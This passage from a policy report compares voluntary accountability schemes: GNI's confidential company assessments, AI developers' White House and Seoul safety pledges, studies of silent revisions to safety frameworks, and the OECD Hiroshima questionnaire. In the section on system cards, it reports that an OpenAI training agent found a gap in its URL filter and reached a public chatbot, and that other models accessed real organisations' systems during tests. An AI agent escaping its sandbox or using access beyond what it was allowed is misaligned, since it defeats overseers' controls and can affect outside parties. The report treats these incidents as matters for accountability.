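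Where no measurement exists, auditors can certify procedures instead, as in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. For example, they can confirm that an AI developer has a risk committee and a written testing policy. Responsible Care suggests that such certification may not reduce the danger unless someone also checks what the procedures produce.

Gujarat's plants also could not leave the system, and the regulator could shut them down. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. Some were probably exempt or had closed, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the ordinary system were among those that did not file. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably have more trouble with developers that leave or do not report.

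The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have begun to collude with them. That risk would arise sooner in an AI scheme if the assessors and the people checking them came from the same few organisations.

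## The Global Network Initiative's assessments of technology companies

Outside assessors examine the member companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Their reports stay confidential, and the public gets a summary. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors sent their readings to a regulator that could close a plant.

GNI is a voluntary scheme for technology companies. Its members accept principles on privacy and free expression. These apply when a government demands a user's data, orders a company to remove content or wants it to restrict communications. Companies have some good reasons to keep the evidence used in their assessments secret, since it may identify a user or help a government overcome the company's next refusal.

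### Who belongs to GNI

In November 2005 a group of internet companies asked BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, and Harvard's Berkman Center to help them explore the growing risks to their users' rights. BSR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, then ran the talks that led to GNI's launch in October 2008, according to BSR's *What Does the Global Network Initiative Tell Us* (2010). Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies.

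The Global Network Initiative (GNI) had 125 members in 2025, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its members are companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors. The companies include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zoom, the Wikimedia Foundation, the equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia, and phone companies such as Orange and MTN. Some of these companies also train AI models, but GNI assesses how they protect users' rights, not whether their models are dangerous.

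All four groups have seats on the Board. A voting template in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) follows the Board's balance, giving companies six of the 12 votes, civil society three, academics two and investors one. A company cannot vote on its own assessment.

### One assessment from start to finish

After a year of membership, a company answers GNI's questions about its own policies and presents the answers to the Board. An outside assessment follows, and then another every two or three years.

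GNI's Accountability Committee accredits and trains a pool of assessors. The company picks any assessor from the pool and negotiates the fee directly, so the assessor's client is the company it assesses, as in Gujarat's ordinary audit system. Assessors must follow a gifts policy. For 12 months after an assessment, they may not take a job with the company or do more GNI-related work for it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*. But the next assessment is usually at least two years away, so this rule would not stop the company from hiring the same assessor again.

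The assessor begins with the company's procedures. GNI's questions include whether the company insists that governments follow their own laws and whether it interprets their demands narrowly. The company may draft most of the answers itself, but the assessor then has to check them. GNI suggests keeping some answers very short, such as 50 words on how the company's board oversees its commitments.

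The assessor also looks at about eight cases, using original documents and interviews with the people who handled them. GNI suggests that four should concern specific government demands and at least two should show how the company looks for risks in advance. In the 2021/22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases at 11 companies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). The case reviews are an advantage over the chemical industry's certificates, which mostly concerned procedures, because a company may have an excellent written policy on government demands and not follow it.

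GNI's non-company members can suggest cases, but the company and its assessor make the final choice. If they reject a suggestion, the assessor must list it in the confidential report and explain why. This makes it harder for a company to leave out a case already known to be embarrassing, but outsiders can suggest only cases they have heard about. GNI also discourages everyone involved from choosing cases that the company cannot describe in enough detail, so the most secret demands are among the least likely to be examined.

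The company then reviews the draft twice, and can correct errors and remove information for reasons such as legal privilege, user privacy or competition. The assessor may include non-public information only with the company's express permission, but must state whether it had enough access to carry out the assessment.

A task force from the Accountability Committee gets three weeks to read the report online, without downloading or printing it. Its members then question the company and the assessor for at least an hour. The assessor may not reveal non-public information that is not in the report, even to answer a question.

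The task force decides whether the company is trying in good faith to put GNI's principles into practice and is improving over time. If its members cannot agree, they vote. A favourable finding needs at least eight of the 12 votes, including at least half of each group's votes. Two of the three civil society members, or the one investor, could therefore block it.

The toolkit does not specify whether a company that misses this threshold has failed, or whether an adverse finding needs the same majority. If it does, four of the six company representatives could block an adverse finding against another company. Disagreement on the EITI's Board similarly protected the Philippines.

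GNI's Board makes the final decision. GNI then publishes the finding for each company in its annual report, but the company can exclude any non-public information. The company must also publish its own account, normally within six months and in any format. Facebook's Matt Perault wrote one for an assessment covering late 2013 to late 2015. He described the assessor's documents and interviews and said the Board had found that Facebook complied with the principles. GNI now tells companies to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass" when they announce results early.

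### Findings and penalties

Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reported that the Board found in favour of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in the 2013/14 round. An earlier round had concentrated on the three companies' policies and procedures. In 2015/16 the Board again found in favour of all three, as well as Facebook and LinkedIn (Global Network Initiative, 2016).

All eight findings up to that point were favourable. GNI assessed 11 companies in each of the next two rounds and six in 2025, and no company is publicly known to have received an adverse finding.

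The companies may have deserved these results, since those with the worst records have little reason to join. But the test is also lenient, because a company can mishandle an individual demand and still be making a good-faith effort. The Global Network Initiative acknowledges that it cannot determine whether a company with billions of users acts properly on each of the thousands of government requests it receives every year. Readers of the public summaries cannot tell whether the companies did well, the test was easy or the Board was generous.

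If an assessor identifies a problem, the company must write a corrective action plan with a timetable and ways to measure success. If the company still falls short, the Board can put it under special review for 120 days and extend the review for as long as the company needs. The Board can also end the company's membership. These powers resemble the EITI's, but GNI has nothing like the EITI's automatic suspension for late data. The Board decides case by case whether to begin a special review.

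Expulsion would embarrass a company and exclude it from a forum where it can hear from human rights groups, but it would not take away the company's users or its right to operate.

### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

In 2013, news reports revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's electronic surveillance and technology companies' reported role in it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since 2008, resigned on 10 October 2013.

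EFF said it no longer had confidence that GNI's companies could speak freely about their privacy and security systems. Its main concern was that the government had blocked the companies from sharing crucial information, not that they were lying, so it did not want to sign joint statements with them.

According to Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*, EFF's resignation letter said that human rights experts in GNI told the companies about the dangers vulnerable people faced, and in return the companies were expected to be frank about how far their systems could protect those people. Secrecy orders prevented the companies from being frank. EFF also doubted that any audit of a company, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced.

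GNI responded mainly by trying to change the law, which was sensible because it could not release its members from a legal duty of secrecy. In July 2013 it had already joined companies and campaigners in asking the US government to be more open about surveillance. After EFF left, it backed six technology companies calling for reform. It then signed an open letter to Congress welcoming the USA FREEDOM Act, a surveillance reform bill, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013).

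The Global Network Initiative issued favourable findings on Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in January 2014, three months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned from the initiative. The *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that legal privilege and other concerns had limited the assessors' access to information. That was candid, but readers could not tell how much the missing evidence might have changed the result.

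GNI now expects companies to tell the assessor, as specifically as they can, what they are withholding. This helps when a company is protecting a trade secret or a lawyer's advice, but not when the law forbids the company to reveal even that a secret order exists. In that case, the assessor may report in good faith that access was sufficient. An AI developer doing classified work for a government could put its assessor in the same position.

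GNI lost another outside member in February 2016, when New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights resigned. The center's co-directors addressed their resignation letter to GNI's executive director and its chair (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

### The 2025 round

Verizon, MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom completed assessments in 2025, and GNI reported on them on 4 November 2026. It was Google's fifth assessment, Meta's fourth, and the first for MTN, Wikimedia and Zoom.

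Some of the recommendations are specific. GNI recommended that Zoom set up a human rights function under a senior executive, a topic GNI's standard questions cover. It advised MTN to simplify its digital rights handbook for non-expert regional staff. It advised Wikimedia to write down standard procedures so that it responds consistently to demands from different governments (Global Network Initiative, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, 2026). These recommendations show where a company's procedures were weak, but not whether any user was harmed as a result.

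The round was the first under rules that GNI revised in 2024. Previously, only Board members could read the assessors' reports. Now the task force does the main review, and it can include people from the wider membership, who may know more about a particular country than anyone on the Board. Companies can also present a difficult case for discussion before their assessment, while the advice may still be useful. If a company later uses that case as one of its eight, the assessor checks that the presentation was accurate and complete.

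Another change lets companies reuse independently checked evidence that they have complied with certain laws. Google, for example, had built the requirements of the European Union's Digital Services Act into its existing risk assessments. GNI sees such cases as proof that voluntary commitments help companies prepare for regulation. They may help, but the evidence is mostly the companies' own descriptions of how they complied.

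The assessments are slow for an industry that changes so quickly. For companies that had been assessed before, the review period began in April or October 2022, depending on their place in the timetable, so the public summary appeared about four years after some of the conduct it covered. The timetable also left a gap of six months or a year after the previous round, and assessors could take cases from that gap only by exception. GNI assessed Microsoft, Cloudflare, Ericsson and Nokia in 2026 and will publish the results in 2027. A frontier AI developer might have replaced a model several times before a report on this schedule came out.

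### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

Information drops out at each stage between the company's files and the public.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Internal documents and staff interviews, except what the company withholds |
| Task force and Board | The assessor's report, after the company has removed confidential material |
| Public | The finding and a summary, with cases grouped together and mostly anonymous |

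Suppose a government orders a phone company to hand over a journalist's call records, and the company persuades officials to accept much less. The assessor may read the order and interview the lawyer who handled it. The task force may learn the country and the outcome but not the legal advice. The public may learn only that an unnamed phone company in an unnamed country narrowed a demand for data.

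The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* explains that GNI groups and anonymises cases so that companies can keep resisting excessive demands. The argument is convincing in this example, because if the company had to publish the case, the officials might refuse to compromise next time or punish its local staff. The company would then have good reason to withhold such cases from assessors. Under GNI's rules, human rights groups can at least question the company about some of them.

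The public cannot check the finding, so it has to trust those groups. But the groups are not allowed to publish what they read or what anyone said at the meeting. A task force member who thinks a finding is wrong can attach a signed statement, which goes to the Board, not the public. Someone with a serious objection can do little in public except resign, and each such resignation leaves one fewer critic inside to question the companies.

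GNI keeps confidential how each task force member voted, whether the assessor had enough access, and which suggested cases the company and assessor rejected. It could publish the vote totals, the assessor's statement on access, and the number of rejected cases without identifying users or revealing how a company resisted a government, but its rules do not require it to publish any of these.

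## AI companies' safety pledges, frameworks and system cards

Frontier AI developers have made two large sets of joint safety promises, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set provided for an outside assessor of the kind GNI uses, or gave anyone the authority to rule that a company had broken a promise. Researchers have since compared the companies' published documents with the promises, and the findings show how AI companies report on safety without outside enforcement.

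### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, which include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

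The companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations, its effects on society and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. For the July signatories, this promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without having to publish a report. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Companies could still leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they judged it irresponsible to publish them.

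The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text includes no penalty for breaking them. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The 16 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. If they could not, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

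The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach later if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. A company may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets no penalty and appoints nobody to decide whether a company has kept its promises.

Most of the signatories published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul, appear on neither list. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every published framework about 19 months after the deadline,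 still found only twelve developers with one.

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access.

### How companies scored on the White House pledges

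Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 signatories, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

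The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because the study gave the points to companies that make no sound or image models. The commitment to protect children was so vague that Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step. Meta earned a point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

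The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. The zeros show that the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept their promise to protect their weights. They do not show that security was poor, because the companies had not promised to publish how they protected the weights, and too much detail could help a thief.

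Reporting was the only commitment that companies had to fulfill in public. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. OpenAI, which scored highest, did not earn the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

These scores are two years old. The study recommended that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish an account of their actions six months after signing.

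### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The first frameworks written for Seoul disappointed some of their intended users. At the Paris summit, the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained about phrases such as "we may decide" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Sara Hooker of Cohere, which had signed the pledge and published a framework, questioned how useful voluntary commitments would be in the long term.

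Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the twelve frameworks in much more detail, scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

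The table shows their results beside the White House scores. The two studies used very different tests, so companies' scores are comparable only within a column.

| Company | White House pledges, end of 2024 | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
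| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |

The framework scores are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices, and some of the methods may not exist yet for AI. But a company that adopted its competitors' best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit.

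The commonest gaps were in the parts that an outsider would most need:

- No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability.
- No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.
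- Nine companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored 10% at most.
- Plans for keeping control of a model that works against its developer were mostly descriptions of future research.

The Seoul text says, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Most companies instead used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", so nobody could test whether their thresholds had been breached.

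Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. The version of Anthropic's framework in the study allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. That may be reasonable for one company, since its own model would add little danger. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can give all the others permission to lower their requirements.

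The study has weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores measure what a document contains, so a company could score well by promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, and Meta's made more explicit commitments on some points.

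### Changes that companies did not announce

A company can avoid breaking a promise in its safety framework by rewriting the promise first. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain such changes, and Zhu tested how well they did so.

Zhu collected 43 copies of the frameworks, along with every changelog, announcement or marked-up text in which a company described a revision. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of their consecutive versions sentence by sentence.

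Zhu listed each commitment in the old version, looked for its counterpart in the new one, and then judged whether any change was material. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the promise was (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changes such as renumbering a section did not count.

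Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three cases show how the marking worked:

- Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counted this as announced.
- Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and its changelog mentioned "adjusting" the schedule. Zhu counted this as partly announced, because readers could not tell that reviews had become less frequent.
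- OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so Zhu counted it as silent.

Companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies left 118 of these (30%) out of their accounts and only partly announced another 134, so a reader could not properly identify 64% of the changes.

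| Revision | Material changes | Silent or partly announced | Silent | Share of altered commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
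| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026 without publishing any account of the changes. It had signed the Seoul commitments, so this appears to break its promise to give reasons.

A long explanation of changes to a safety policy can still leave many of them out. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, and Stelling and colleagues praised its extensive reasoning about why the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if safety measures fell behind. But Zhu found that it omitted many smaller changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

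A redline, which marks every change in the text, worked better than prose summaries. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full. The redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose summaries missed one and described another only vaguely.

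Companies sometimes replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But in March 2025, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework this way, deleting the words that covered models able to match the most advanced ones.

### How far to trust these figures

Of the existing commitments that companies changed, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, which presumably made the frameworks stricter in some respects. Including them lowers the share to 48% of all changes. A weaker commitment may also be more honest if the company never expected to keep the original.

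Readers of the companies' accounts could not properly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The accounts completely omitted similar shares of the two, 33% and 30%, but when companies loosened a commitment, they more often mentioned the subject without saying that the rule had become looser. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a changelog may simply describe the themes they had in mind.

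The marking depended heavily on judgement. A Claude model did the first round, and 165 of the 392 changes were made by Anthropic, Claude's developer. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person marked the documents independently. When two other Claude models marked a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether the company had announced a change fully or only partly.

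Zhu's late re-examination cut the share of silent changes from 53% to 30%, but the broader share, which also includes partly announced changes, fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the broader share to 49%. These accounts therefore probably leave readers unable to identify around half or more of what changed, but the share that companies leave out entirely is much less certain. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so it is also unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

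### System cards and unwelcome findings

The system cards that developers publish with their models vary in detail, even between models from the same company. Stelling and colleagues left them out of their scoring partly for this reason.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The draft framework then in place had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, which came out in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI published no explanation of the revision, so an outsider cannot tell whether it had found the thresholds badly designed or merely inconvenient.

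OpenAI has published several findings that a company concerned only with its image would have withheld. In July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company also said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

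OpenAI made a more serious admission in September. An agent it was training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September the agent found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), acknowledged that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

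Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Companies have little reason to invent such incidents, so these disclosures are more believable than a claim that nothing went wrong. But readers cannot tell from these reports whether a company has disclosed every incident.

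### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check the date and wording of a framework if someone has kept the old copies, but even this is getting harder as companies add documents. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the law, and OpenAI has a similar one, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its legal framework without mentioning the move in its account of the revision. The legal framework's changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot compare the changelog with the texts.

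Outsiders can test some claims about a released model if the company has named a test and a passing score. In December 2025, xAI's framework required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a published test of honesty. The standard was low, but a university could have run the test to check whether xAI's models met it. In June 2026, xAI replaced this requirement with a general statement that the company would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

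Claims about a company's internal operations are much harder to check, even when they are precise. After the August pause, OpenAI said its new monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff would pause the work unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). An auditor could easily check both limits against the system's logs, which record when each alert and pause happened, but OpenAI holds those logs.

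Incidents that reach somebody else's computers are an exception. The operator of the chatbot that OpenAI's agent visited may have a record of the visit, and the organisations whose systems other models entered may have records too. Any such records would be independent of the company's, as reconciliation in mining requires. But no pledge requires companies to tell the affected organisations about an incident, or makes anyone responsible for comparing their records with the company's.

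Outside testers can see more than the public, but the frameworks do little to protect their independence. All twelve frameworks scored zero on a commitment to let these testers report independently and without suppression.

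## The Hiroshima questionnaire and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards and safety frameworks are hard to compare because each company decides what to write about. Two projects put the same questions to every company. In the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, companies describe their own practices, and an intergovernmental organisation publishes the answers. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score companies on how much they disclose, whether or not the companies cooperate. (A foundation model is a large AI model that companies adapt for many different products.)

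### How the questionnaire works

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan and drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic policy body, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

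The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes, who handles incidents, how people can recognise AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for society more broadly.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 submissions by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea, but not Meta or xAI.

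Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The same rule applied in the first round. The OECD may ask for supporting information that stays private, but it is not required to.

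An organisation that reports gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. The OECD may remove an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, has ignored a request for more information, has given inaccurate answers or has acted inconsistently with its answers. These grounds are sensible, but the rules do not make anyone responsible for checking whether answers are accurate. Someone would have to discover a falsehood by other means and bring it to the OECD.

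Removal would also do a company little harm, since the OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Removal would not affect companies that have never reported, because they have no listing.

### One question, two answers

Question 1c asks how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. Its example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic and OpenAI published their answers on 15 April 2025.

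Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question in one sentence, which directs readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in five paragraphs, and some of its claims are specific enough for an outsider to check.

| OpenAI's claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
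| More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o | Someone with OpenAI's list of testers |
| They had access to versions of the model for several months before release | The testers |
| Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming, and METR tested its autonomy | Apollo and METR, from their own records |
| OpenAI's red-teaming is "rigorous" | Nobody, until someone defines "rigorous" |

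OpenAI's answer is more precise, but it mostly describes the effort that went into testing. It gives the number of languages the testers spoke, but not how often they got past the safeguards or whether their findings ever delayed a release. OpenAI links to its system cards for results.

Anthropic's linked page may contain more detail than OpenAI's whole answer. But Anthropic can change the page at any time, so a later reader cannot be sure it shows what the company reported in April 2025. Both answers pass the OECD's check because both companies responded to the question and supplied links.

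About a third of the 24 organisations relied heavily on links, and some used them in place of an answer. Submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital submitted 43 pages but marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

### What the OECD and its critics found

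In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports. In its press release, the OECD said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD, 2025). The evidence was the developers' own accounts, so the OECD could conclude only that they reported taking such steps.

Some of the detailed findings are easier to believe because they do not make the companies look good. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that few organisations had adopted technical tools for tracing AI-generated content, and that organisations worked less with civil society than with universities and governments.

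Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Many described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked. Some organisations described one model and others their whole company, which made their answers hard to compare. The study came from the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the researchers had no obvious motive to be harsh.

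The questions caused part of the problem. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which let a company confirm that it had a policy without explaining what the policy required. Question 1d, for example, asked whether a company used incident reports to help identify risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both answered "yes", but a company that had read one such report could truthfully answer "yes" too.

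In interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, many said they valued coordinating departments and clarifying responsibilities as much as the finished document, according to OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. This benefit is plausible, and it does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the answers. But the interviews covered only organisations that had chosen to take part and had completed a report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire submitted answers.

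Supporters hope that the reports will become a common body of evidence for governments. The OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency* compares them to the standard disclosures in which large banks describe their risks. However, bank supervisors can inspect a bank's records and punish it for false statements, while the Hiroshima framework has standard questions but no supervisors with those powers.

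### The 2026 round

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, with a simpler format intended to attract smaller companies. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it, according to OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI but not Anthropic, although a company can report without pledging first.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says it received 31 reports between June and September, so at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged seem not to have reported by then. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September to include them in its next analysis, but by November it was accepting them until 15 January 2027. The extension may bring in more reports, but it also shows that a missed deadline matters much less here than in the EITI, which suspends countries for late data.

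The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers on several questions, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described assessing the whole system around a model, including the tools it can use and the data it can reach.

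Such counts make reports easier to compare, but they don't help anyone verify them. A ticked box contains even less that can be checked than a vague paragraph, which might at least mention a tester or a date.

The European Union's rules may offer one partial check. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* cites an analysis by the French organisation CeSIA, which found that 80% of the new questions cover matters that EU rules also address. An EU official with a developer's compliance documents could compare them with its public answers to the OECD. This would reveal inconsistencies, but not a false claim made to both bodies.

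### How researchers score transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in 2023 and is run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It has 100 indicators, each of which asks about something a company could make public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, substantially revised the list for the third edition:

- 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy.
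- 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the tests of its safeguards.
- 36 concern its use, including who uses it, how the company enforces its rules and whether it reports security incidents.

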